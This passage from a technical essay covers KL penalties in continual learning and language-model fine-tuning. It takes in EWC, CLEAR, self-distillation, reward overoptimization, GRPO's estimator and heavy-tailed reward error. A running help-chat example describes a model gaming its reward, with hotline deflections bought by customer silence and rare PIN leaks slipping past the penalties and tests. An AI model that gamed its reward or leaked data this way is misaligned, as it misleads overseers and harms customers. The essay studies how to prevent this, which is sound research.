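On a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, penalizing changes to all parameters equally reduced forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task. Weighting the penalty on each parameter by its Fisher information allowed both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on ten Atari games in alternation, with each game counting for at most one point. Agents trained with the Fisher-weighted penalty learned to play several games, while an agent trained without it never retained more than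 one, and its total score stayed below 1.

The link to KL comes from a short expansion. Let $\theta^*$ be the old weights and $\delta$ a small change to them. The KL between the old and changed policies is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so its slope there must be zero and the first term that remains is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^*+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j.$$

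Keeping only the terms with $i = j$ gives the elastic penalty with $\lambda = 1$. The other direction of KL has the same quadratic term, so the two directions agree for small changes. Elastic weight consolidation is a local approximation to a KL penalty averaged over the situations of the old task, and it needs no old data once $F$ has been computed.

The quadratic approximation is inaccurate for rare acts. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of the PIN leak. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, or about one in a million, so the penalty on changing it is extremely weak. Raising the leak's probability from one in a million to one in 100 moves the log-odds by 9.2. The approximation gives a penalty of about 0.00004 nats for this change, but the true KL is 0.082 nats, roughly 2,000 times as much. The method therefore gives little protection to weights that affect only things the model almost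 never does.

### Reinforcement learning and stored experience

Schwarz and colleagues note that Learning without Forgetting does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Their own method, Progress & Compress, splits the system in two. An active network learns each new task freely and can draw on features from a second network, the knowledge base. Afterwards, training copies the new skill into the knowledge base by minimizing

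$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi^{\text{KB}})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\theta^{\text{KB}} - \theta^{\text{KB}}_{k-1}\|^2_{\gamma F^*_{k-1}}.$$

The KL term pulls the knowledge base toward $\pi_k$, the policy that has just learned task $k$, so it transfers new behavior. The second term, a version of the elastic penalty, protects old behavior. The size of the distillation loss does not depend on the scale of the rewards, which is a practical advantage over a reference penalty, whose $\beta$ has to be chosen to suit that scale.

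On a sequence of Atari games, the active network scored 125% to 129% as high as a network trained only on the new game. Networks with only the elastic penalty reached about half the single-game network's score, because the accumulated penalties restricted their learning too much.

The penalty in Progress & Compress re-centers on the latest weights after each task, and a factor $\gamma$ below 1 gradually weakens the influence of older tasks. Schwarz and colleagues consider this graceful forgetting useful because a network of fixed size needs room for new skills. In a small test with scrambled digits, the original elastic penalty preserved the first task better. For a company with a vetted checkpoint, such forgetting is a serious defect because the oldest behavior is what testers approved.

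CLEAR, the method of Rolnick and colleagues, stores past experience and mixes it with new experience, usually half and half. On the stored part it adds a cloning loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} = \sum_a \mu(a \mid h)\,\ln\frac{\mu(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)},$$

where $h$ is the network's internal state and $\mu$ is the policy that acted when the experience was recorded. This is forward KL again, and Rolnick and colleagues chose the direction deliberately, because it keeps the current policy from giving zero probability to anything the past policy would have done. A second term keeps the network's estimates of future reward close to their old values. The table shows average scores over the whole of training on the three tasks from the forgetting experiment.

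| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Replay without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| Replay with cloning (CLEAR) | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

Most of the gain comes from replaying old experience, and cloning adds a smaller amount. CLEAR learned a fourth task equally well whether it came early or late in the sequence, so protecting old skills did not slow the learning of new ones.

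*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) applies a similar idea to image classification. Its method, Dark Experience Replay, stores a small set of past examples with the outputs the network gave at the time, and trains the network to keep matching those outputs. It beat the competing methods on standard benchmarks and was better calibrated than plain replay, meaning its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

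Storing old examples fixes much of this weakness in Learning without Forgetting, because the penalty then applies to old situations as well as new ones. But as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out, this protects only what the memory preserves. A phone company that stored 5,000 randomly chosen chats would most likely have none from a hospital caller.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

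All these methods assume that keeping outputs or weights close to their old values preserves old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how closely forgetting follows KL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on math, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from elsewhere, and others used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

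At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version in which a small network learns to classify digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counts as a correct answer. They measured forgetting as lost accuracy at recognizing clothes, which the network had learned earlier. Across roughly 500 runs per method, forward KL from the starting network, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, so a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Reverse KL, the usual direction, came close at 0.93. The Fisher-weighted change in weights, which the elastic penalty is based on, reached only 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

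Reinforcement learning has this advantage because it is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. With a yes-or-no reward, each step shifts the model toward its own accepted answers while keeping their relative proportions. As with the PIN leak, keeping those proportions is the lowest-KL way to make an outcome certain. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward someone else's answers, which may be equally correct but worded in ways the model would rarely choose. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated on-policy steps lead to the always-successful policy closest in KL to the starting point, provided that the set of policies the network can represent has a certain convex shape. For neural networks this set generally lacks that shape, so the theorem describes a tendency.

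Two further experiments support this account. In one, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot as little as full reinforcement learning, while a method that trained on both good and bad answers from another source forgot as much as supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own answers, not from learning from bad ones. In the other, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the lowest-KL set of correct labels for the toy task. A network trained on these labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

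*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) also found that on-policy training causes less forgetting, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. The study trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. With Llama 8B on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning gained 11.1 points on the target task and lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Across models, methods and tasks, however, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

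Pooling tasks may explain part of the weakness, since KL values on the arithmetic puzzles were in the hundreds while some on general knowledge were below 10. But the relation was also uneven within a single model. The table shows four results for Qwen 1.5B.

| Training | Target task | Forward KL | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
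| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | General knowledge | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | General knowledge | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning | Arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 points |

The run with a KL of 34.9 forgot almost nothing, while the run with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so small differences between rows mean little, but these two KLs differ more than tenfold. A low KL usually went with little forgetting, yet no single threshold would have separated the safe runs from the damaging ones. A developer using KL as an alarm would have to calibrate the threshold for each task and training method.

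The good results did not come from a KL penalty either. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. Chen and colleagues compared $\beta = 0.05$ with no penalty and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models on instruction following. A deployed model that learns from its own conversations gets most of the protection against forgetting without a penalty. It does not need fresh data at every step, because Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on answers regenerated once per pass through the data caused little or no forgetting. But in a simulation with simple bell curves, on-policy training also began to forget when the new behavior was far enough from anything the starting policy did.

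### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many corrections a company has only an example of the right answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train on-policy from such examples, using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and a worked example, while the student is given only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's.

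For instance, the help chat might give outdated roaming prices from memory but correct ones when the new price list is in its prompt. Self-distillation would train it directly to give the correct price without the list, while basing the rest of the answer on how the model already responds. A KL penalty toward the old checkpoint would penalize this correction.

In a test on software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without an example and all of them with one in its prompt. The model with the example served as the teacher, and its KL from the original model was 0.68 nats, against 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. In another test, models learned facts about natural disasters in 2025. The self-distilled model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of questions that used the facts indirectly, while the model trained by supervised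 fine-tuning scored 80% on both. A single self-distilled model also learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from the examples in its prompt.

*iSDFT* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for continual learning in language models, and *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) develops a theory that compares self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that the result depends on both the divergence and whose text the student trains on. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, the divergence should be $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, but they found that the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$,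 worked best in practice.

Self-distillation has a weakness as a safety brake because the teacher is normally a running average of the student's recent weights. The teacher therefore drifts along with the student, and nothing in the loss refers to the model that testers approved. Students can also pick up the teacher's habits, and some began answers with "Based on the text..." although they had seen no text. A company could instead use the vetted checkpoint as a permanent teacher, but the checkpoint would not learn later corrections, so it would become more outdated with each one.

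### Rare acts and the direction of KL

A company could borrow several of these techniques for a vetted checkpoint. It could store the release-test conversations with the checkpoint's output probabilities, as CLEAR does with past experience, and penalize departures from those probabilities during later training. It could include conversations with hospital callers as often as it liked, even if they rarely write in. It could also keep the recorded probabilities fixed permanently, which neither Learning without Forgetting nor Progress & Compress does.

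The evidence that these techniques work is harder to apply to reinforcement learning after deployment, because the studies measure average performance on old tasks. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks but averaged the scores with those from three other tasks, so a 10-point loss on one safety benchmark would lower the average by only 2 points. A help chat that started to leak a PIN in 1 of 100 replies would be unusable, even though its old skills would be intact and its accuracy would fall by at most one point.

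Forward KL has the same blind spot. For a leak that rises from $p$ to $q$, with everything else in proportion, it is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $q$ at 1 in 100, the first term is about −0.00001 and the second about 0.01005, for a total of 0.010 nats. Forward KL weights the leak's log-ratio by how often the reference leaks, which is almost never. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 1% of probability that the other replies together have lost. A new greeting that took over 1% of replies would incur the same penalty. The penalty in the usual direction is about eight times as large.

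| Change in the help chat | KL, usual direction | Forward KL | Forward KL at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN leaks rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.010 nats | 0.090 nats |
| Hotline replies rise from 10% to 50% | 0.51 nats | 0.37 nats | 0.13 nats |
| Hotline replies rise from 10% to 100% | 2.3 nats | infinite | infinite |

Forward KL rules out the complete loss of a common reply, as in the last row, but it does little to limit acts that are rare under the checkpoint. With a budget of 0.001 nats of forward KL, any act can rise to about 1 in 1,000, whether its probability under the checkpoint was one in a million, one in a billion or zero. The same budget in the usual direction limits a one-in-a-million act to 1 in 4,400 and a one-in-a-billion act to 1 in 10,500, and rules out an act with zero probability. Those limits are still loose, but the forward cap would stay at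 about 1 in 1,000 even if the vetting were perfect.

The temperature in Learning without Forgetting gives the leak far more weight in the loss. Setting $T = 2$ takes square roots of the probabilities, which turns one in a million into about 1 in 1,000. The penalty for the leak is then 0.090 nats, more than two-thirds of the penalty for the hotline shift, compared with less than 3% at $T = 1$. Li and Hoiem reported that the exact measure of similarity made little difference, but they judged by average accuracy, which rare acts barely affect. The calculation treats the leak as a single choice between two outcomes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and softening would also give more weight to all the harmless unlikely ones.

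## KL penalties in language-model training, from human feedback to reasoning models

Language-model developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to keep a model from exploiting errors in its reward, whereas continual-learning methods protect old skills. The help chat's problem with silent customers is closer to reward exploitation. All the experiments below took place before release, so no customer was using the models while they changed.

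### A penalty that adjusts itself

The penalty is older than large language models. Lambert traces it to *Sequence Tutor* (2017), in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues used KL control to fine-tune networks that generate sequences. Two years later came *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler and colleagues, with its controller for keeping the KL near a target. After each step, the controller updates β as follows:

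$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\big(1 + 0.1\,\max\{-0.2,\ \min\{0.2,\ x\}\}\big), \qquad x = \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}^*} - 1.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}^*$ is the target and $x$ is the KL's relative distance from it. If the KL is 10% too high, β rises by 1%. Once the KL is more than 20% off in either direction, the change in β is capped at 2%. Runs with different random seeds ended up at the same KL, which made them easier to compare.

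This controller is slow to limit drift. Suppose the help chat has settled at β = 0.1 and 45% hotline replies, and the hotline's reward advantage then grows from 0.2 to 0.5. Keeping the share at 45% now requires a β of 0.25, which takes the controller at least 47 steps to reach. The controller also lowers β when the KL is below the target, so it lets the policy drift out to the target whether or not the extra drift is useful. A company guarding a vetted checkpoint would want only the part of the rule that raises β.

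### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

True utility is expensive to measure because people have to judge every output. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's outputs.

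They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, for a KL of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. In both cases gold reward first rose and then fell, and simple curves in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

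The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. Gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, and at higher KL the model is worse than before training.

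Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n$ = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

With better proxies, gold reward began to decline at a higher KL. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less, since gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

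Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, so they compare it to stopping early. They warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings.

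Early stopping is still useful in a system that learns indefinitely, because training would otherwise never end, but someone has to decide where to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model's scores. A phone company can observe only customer silence, which keeps increasing both before and after the peak, so it can't use silence to tell when to stop.

A KL limit that works for one training method may also be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. They add that very small, well-targeted changes could alter behavior substantially while using little KL, as the PIN leak also illustrates.

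### How much KL the data can support

The best stopping point depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out this dependence in a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, only a share $p$ of all responses is relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain in gold reward is at most

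$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the budget, since moving the average of a bell curve by $\delta$ takes at least $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. The second comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, more KL adds no guaranteed room for improvement and increases the risk of overoptimization.

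Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because the KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, collecting ten times as many raises it by only 2.3 nats.

In the help chat, the useful data is about whether phones work, so audit calls add to it but millions of silent customers don't. The data also includes little about rare situations. If one response in 100,000 is relevant to a hospital caller, 10,000 comparisons support a budget of only 0.18 nats in those conversations. Even that is more than twice what it takes to raise the rate of PIN leaks to 1 in 100. The formula covers average gains when rewards follow a bell curve, so it leaves out rare disasters.

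### Distance and direction

The penalty worked less well as an early stop in an experiment by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, again with a larger gold model as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, the gold model preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 15.7% of the time. With β = 0.01, this win rate peaked at 55.8% during training and fell to 21.0% by the end. The penalty did not hold the model near the peak, where stopping would have kept most of the gain.

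At β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but left it less room to improve. Ono and colleagues tried six values and used the gold win rate to choose 0.01 for this model and 0.1 for another with 1.5 billion parameters.

The paper that introduces SignCert-PO argues that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. SignCert-PO tries to supply the direction. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign can make it reinforce a below-average answer. For each answer, SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign. It then reduces the weight of answers whose signs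 would flip easily and reverses the update for the most fragile ones.

With β = 0.01, SignCert-PO finished with a win rate of 60.0%. With β = 0.001, it also collapsed, so Ono and colleagues recommend combining SignCert-PO with a nonzero KL penalty. The two methods address different problems, and both were still needed.

But SignCert-PO would not help much with hotline replies. Customer silence is measured directly, so there is no reward model to test for fragility. Hotline replies do earn more silence than real answers, so the sign of their advantage is robust even though it is a wrong indicator of whether phones work.

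### How GRPO computes its penalty

The AI company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and it became a standard method for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

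That division changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. When 60% of help-chat customers stay silent, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.49. Dividing by it roughly doubles the reward differences, which has the same effect as halving β. At 99% silence the standard deviation is 0.1, so a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 0.01. The penalty therefore weakens as the proxy reward nears its maximum. Ono and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division.

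GRPO estimates KL from the tokens the model has just written. For each one, let $w$ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. Two common estimates are

$$k_1 = -\ln w, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \ln w.$$

Suppose the help chat's choice between a real answer and the hotline were a single token, and the split had moved from 90–10 to 50–50. For the hotline token, $w$ is 0.2, so $k_1$ is 1.61 and $k_3$ is 0.81. For the answer token, $w$ is 1.8, so $k_1$ is −0.59 and $k_3$ is 0.21. Each token comes up half the time, so both estimates average 0.51 nats, the correct KL. GRPO uses $k_3$, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than $k_1$.

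The trouble starts when training tries to reduce this number. A change in the model's weights affects the average KL in two ways. It changes the estimate for each token, and it changes how often the model writes each token. GRPO adds $k_3$ to its loss and differentiates it on the tokens already sampled, which captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos work out the result for a single choice:

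$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\,\nabla\ln\pi] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\ln\pi] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of forward KL, so a training log can show the correct KL from the learned policy to the checkpoint while the penalty acts on the KL from the checkpoint to the policy.

The difference is large for a rare act. With forward KL as the penalty, the optimal policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The table compares this formula with the exponential tilt for a PIN leak that starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward advantage of 0.4.

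| β | Leaks at the optimum, usual KL | Leaks at the optimum, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 18,000 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 95% |

At β = 0.1, the usual reverse KL penalty keeps leaks rare, while the forward KL penalty that GRPO's gradient follows lets them become dominant. Forward KL mainly penalizes the probability that ordinary replies lose, so shifting probability from them to a leak increases the objective once the leak's reward advantage exceeds β. These results are exact optima for a single choice, and real training would have to sample a leak before it could reinforce one.

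The penalty is even harder to interpret for longer texts. GRPO sums per-token forward KLs over text that the current model wrote, whereas the forward KL between whole texts averages over text from the reference model. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts.

In their experiments, this made little difference at low KL. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on math problems with β = 0.001 had much the same trade-off between reward and KL with the $k_3$ penalty as with a correct one. But the KL was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, and there the $k_3$ version made little progress. Similar average rewards at low KL are also weak evidence about rare acts such as the PIN leak.

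*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of adding the KL penalty when training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. Putting a KL estimate in the reward treats it as a fixed deduction for each sampled answer, while putting it in the loss means differentiating it.

| Estimate and place | Follows the gradient of KL? | Training |
|---|---|---|
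| $k_1$ in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | No, averages zero | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ in the loss (GRPO) | No | Stable |

The correct version, $k_1$ in the reward, also gave better results on math and on science questions outside the training data. The correction takes almost no extra effort or compute, so a developer who relies on the penalty for safety has little reason to skip it.

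It is exact only if the current model wrote the training text. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four versions follows the true gradient when an older checkpoint wrote the text. This is normal after release, because a company collects conversations with one checkpoint and uses them to train the next.

### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

Reasoning models learn largely from tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. According to Lambert, many developers of these models dropped the KL penalty to improve learning. He also considers checked rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, but the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues showed that checked rewards can still be overoptimized.

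Developers can still measure KL without penalizing it. Lambert describes training the open model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0). The reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the KL rose and then fluctuated. He calls this pattern healthy. A very large KL is usually a sign of a bug or a broken model.

Some 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents omit the KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on a penalty coefficient of β = 0.

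These developers worry more about the gap between the model being updated and the model that generated the training text. The weights may change during an agent's task, which can run to more than 20 turns. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks below 5 turns and grew once tasks went beyond 10.

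The regularization that has returned targets this gap. One method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), leaves a token out of the update if its probability has changed too much since the text was written. PPO measures this change as a ratio, while DPPO uses total variation, which here is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Ratios of tiny probabilities are noisy, so using the absolute difference makes training more stable.

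Limiting absolute differences instead of ratios removes a useful obstacle to rare acts becoming common. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the ratio is 100 but the absolute difference is only about 0.0001. Under PPO's ratio limit of 1.2 per round, a ten-thousandfold increase would take roughly 50 rounds. A limit on absolute differences barely restricts the early part of that growth, when the act is still rare enough for a developer to stop it easily.

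### Reference drift

Some practitioners still recommend a KL penalty when training with checked rewards. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, catalogs failures in training runs on one or a few graphics processors. In one failure, which Verma calls reference drift, the reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but KL from the frozen reference grows without limit and the score on a separate test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma attributes this to a penalty too weak to stop the policy from exploiting the reward function.

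As a remedy, Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001, or 0.005 if the model has started to earn reward with repetitive nonsense. Verma also suggests treating a KL of about 0.5 as a warning and setting that limit before the run starts, since the warning signs tend to appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks down. The book presents these values as starting points.

Verma's numbers do not transfer well to other settings. Ono and colleagues saw gold reward collapse at a β of 0.001, Verma's minimum. In their main run, which produced summaries of at most 53 tokens, gold reward peaked at a KL of around 100 nats. Even if Verma's alarm threshold of 0.5 is per token, it would amount to only about 26 nats over 53 tokens, so the alarm would have gone off well before the peak. The right threshold depends on the task, the scale of the reward and the errors in the reward.

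In the summary, Verma also recommends refreshing the reference about every 100 steps, but in the full chapter limits this advice to algorithms designed for a moving reference. If the reference is meant to anchor the model to its original abilities, Verma advises keeping it fixed and raising β or stopping sooner. A vetted checkpoint is such an anchor, and by Ackermann and colleagues' formula, refreshing it ten times could weaken the penalty as much as tenfold.

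A rising reward with a falling test score does not prove that the model is exploiting the reward. Verma describes the same pattern in runs that used different prompt formats for training and testing, and in runs that mistakenly trained the model to imitate its tools' output. The developer still has to read what the model writes to tell these cases apart.

### From a training run to a model in use

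A bad laboratory run harms nobody, because the developer can choose which checkpoint to release. In the summarization experiment, a developer could discard the final checkpoint and release the one from the peak. When training continues after release, customers use each new checkpoint, so the company has to detect a decline as it happens, without a gold model.

Verma's comparison of reward and test scores applies fairly well here, because a company with a vetted checkpoint already has the separate test it used for vetting. It can run that test on every new checkpoint and stop the updates if test scores fall while customer silence and KL rise. The test would catch common problems but often miss rare ones. If PIN leaks had reached 1 in 100 replies, 500 test conversations would contain at least one leak 99% of the time, compared with about 11% of the time at 1 in 4,400.

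The argument for dropping the penalty applies less well to reinforcement learning after deployment, because it relies on rewards that a program can check. A reward based on customer silence is more like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

Choosing β is also harder without a gold model. Before release, the company could copy the laboratory design by having a large language model play the customers and keeping a record of which phones really work. But the resulting β would suit only the errors that the simulation reproduces. If the simulated customers always wrote back when their phones were still broken, the hotline reply would earn less reward than a real answer, and even a very weak penalty would look safe.

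## Heavy-tailed reward error

The help chat's reward can't exceed 1, but other rewards have no upper limit. If the phone company trained on how much each customer spends in the following month, a reply that led to a mistaken order for 5,000 phones would get thousands of times the usual reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty still protects true utility when a few outputs get enormous rewards by mistake. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

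They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. Each output of the reference policy has a value for all three, so all three have a distribution under the reference. The results depend on the tails of these distributions, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values shrinks. The proxy reward is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,\Pr(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

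which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A bell curve is light-tailed. A distribution in which values above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed. It produces a value above 1,000 once in a billion draws, while for a bell curve the chance of a value 1,000 standard deviations above average has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point.

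### Large rewards for almost no KL

Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average. By Theorem 1, for any reward target, however high, and any positive KL limit, however small, some distribution has an average reward above the target and a KL from the reference below the limit.

The proof constructs one by picking a threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of outcomes above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. It scales up the probabilities of all these outcomes by one factor and scales down the rest by another. As with the PIN leak, this is the lowest-KL way to make a group of outcomes more common, so the two-outcome formula gives the KL, with $p = \Pr(U > t)$ and $q = c/t$. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of outcomes now have a reward of at least $t$ each.

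The table applies this with $c = 10$ to a reward that is always at least 1 and exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Its average is 1.5, and outcomes above $t$ average $1.5t$. The last column shows the most that the same KL could move the average of a bell curve, which is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability above $t$, before | Probability above $t$, after | Gain in average reward | KL | Largest gain for a bell curve |
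|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.06 nats | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 nats | 0.55 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 0.024 standard deviations |

A gain of 15 is about 17 standard deviations of this reward, and it requires less KL as the threshold $t$ increases. For large $t$, the KL is roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/p)$. Here $\ln(1/p)$ is $3\ln t$, which grows much more slowly than $t$, so the KL shrinks toward zero. If the tail fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, then $\ln(1/p)$ would equal $t$ and the KL would stay near $c$. For a bell curve, the KL would increase with $t$.

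The gain can also exceed 15. If the probability above $t$ rises to $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $10/t$, a threshold of $10^{12}$ gives a gain of about 380 with a KL divergence of 0.000000015 nats.

Theorem 3 extends this from distributions of rewards to policies. It covers text generation, where each token simply extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof reweights whole texts and then derives the next-token probabilities that would produce them. The theorem doesn't cover conversations, because customers' replies are partly random. But the proof sorts texts by their average reward, which suggests that a long tail would matter in a conversation only if it showed up in the average rewards of different replies. If one customer in a million orders 5,000 phones whatever the help chat writes, the reward has a long tail, but this gives the policy no reason to favor any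 reply.

### Raising β does not remove the problem

With a truly heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum for any β, because the average reward can grow without limit while the KL, and so the penalty, goes to zero. The exponential tilt is also undefined, because its normalizing sum $Z$ is infinite.

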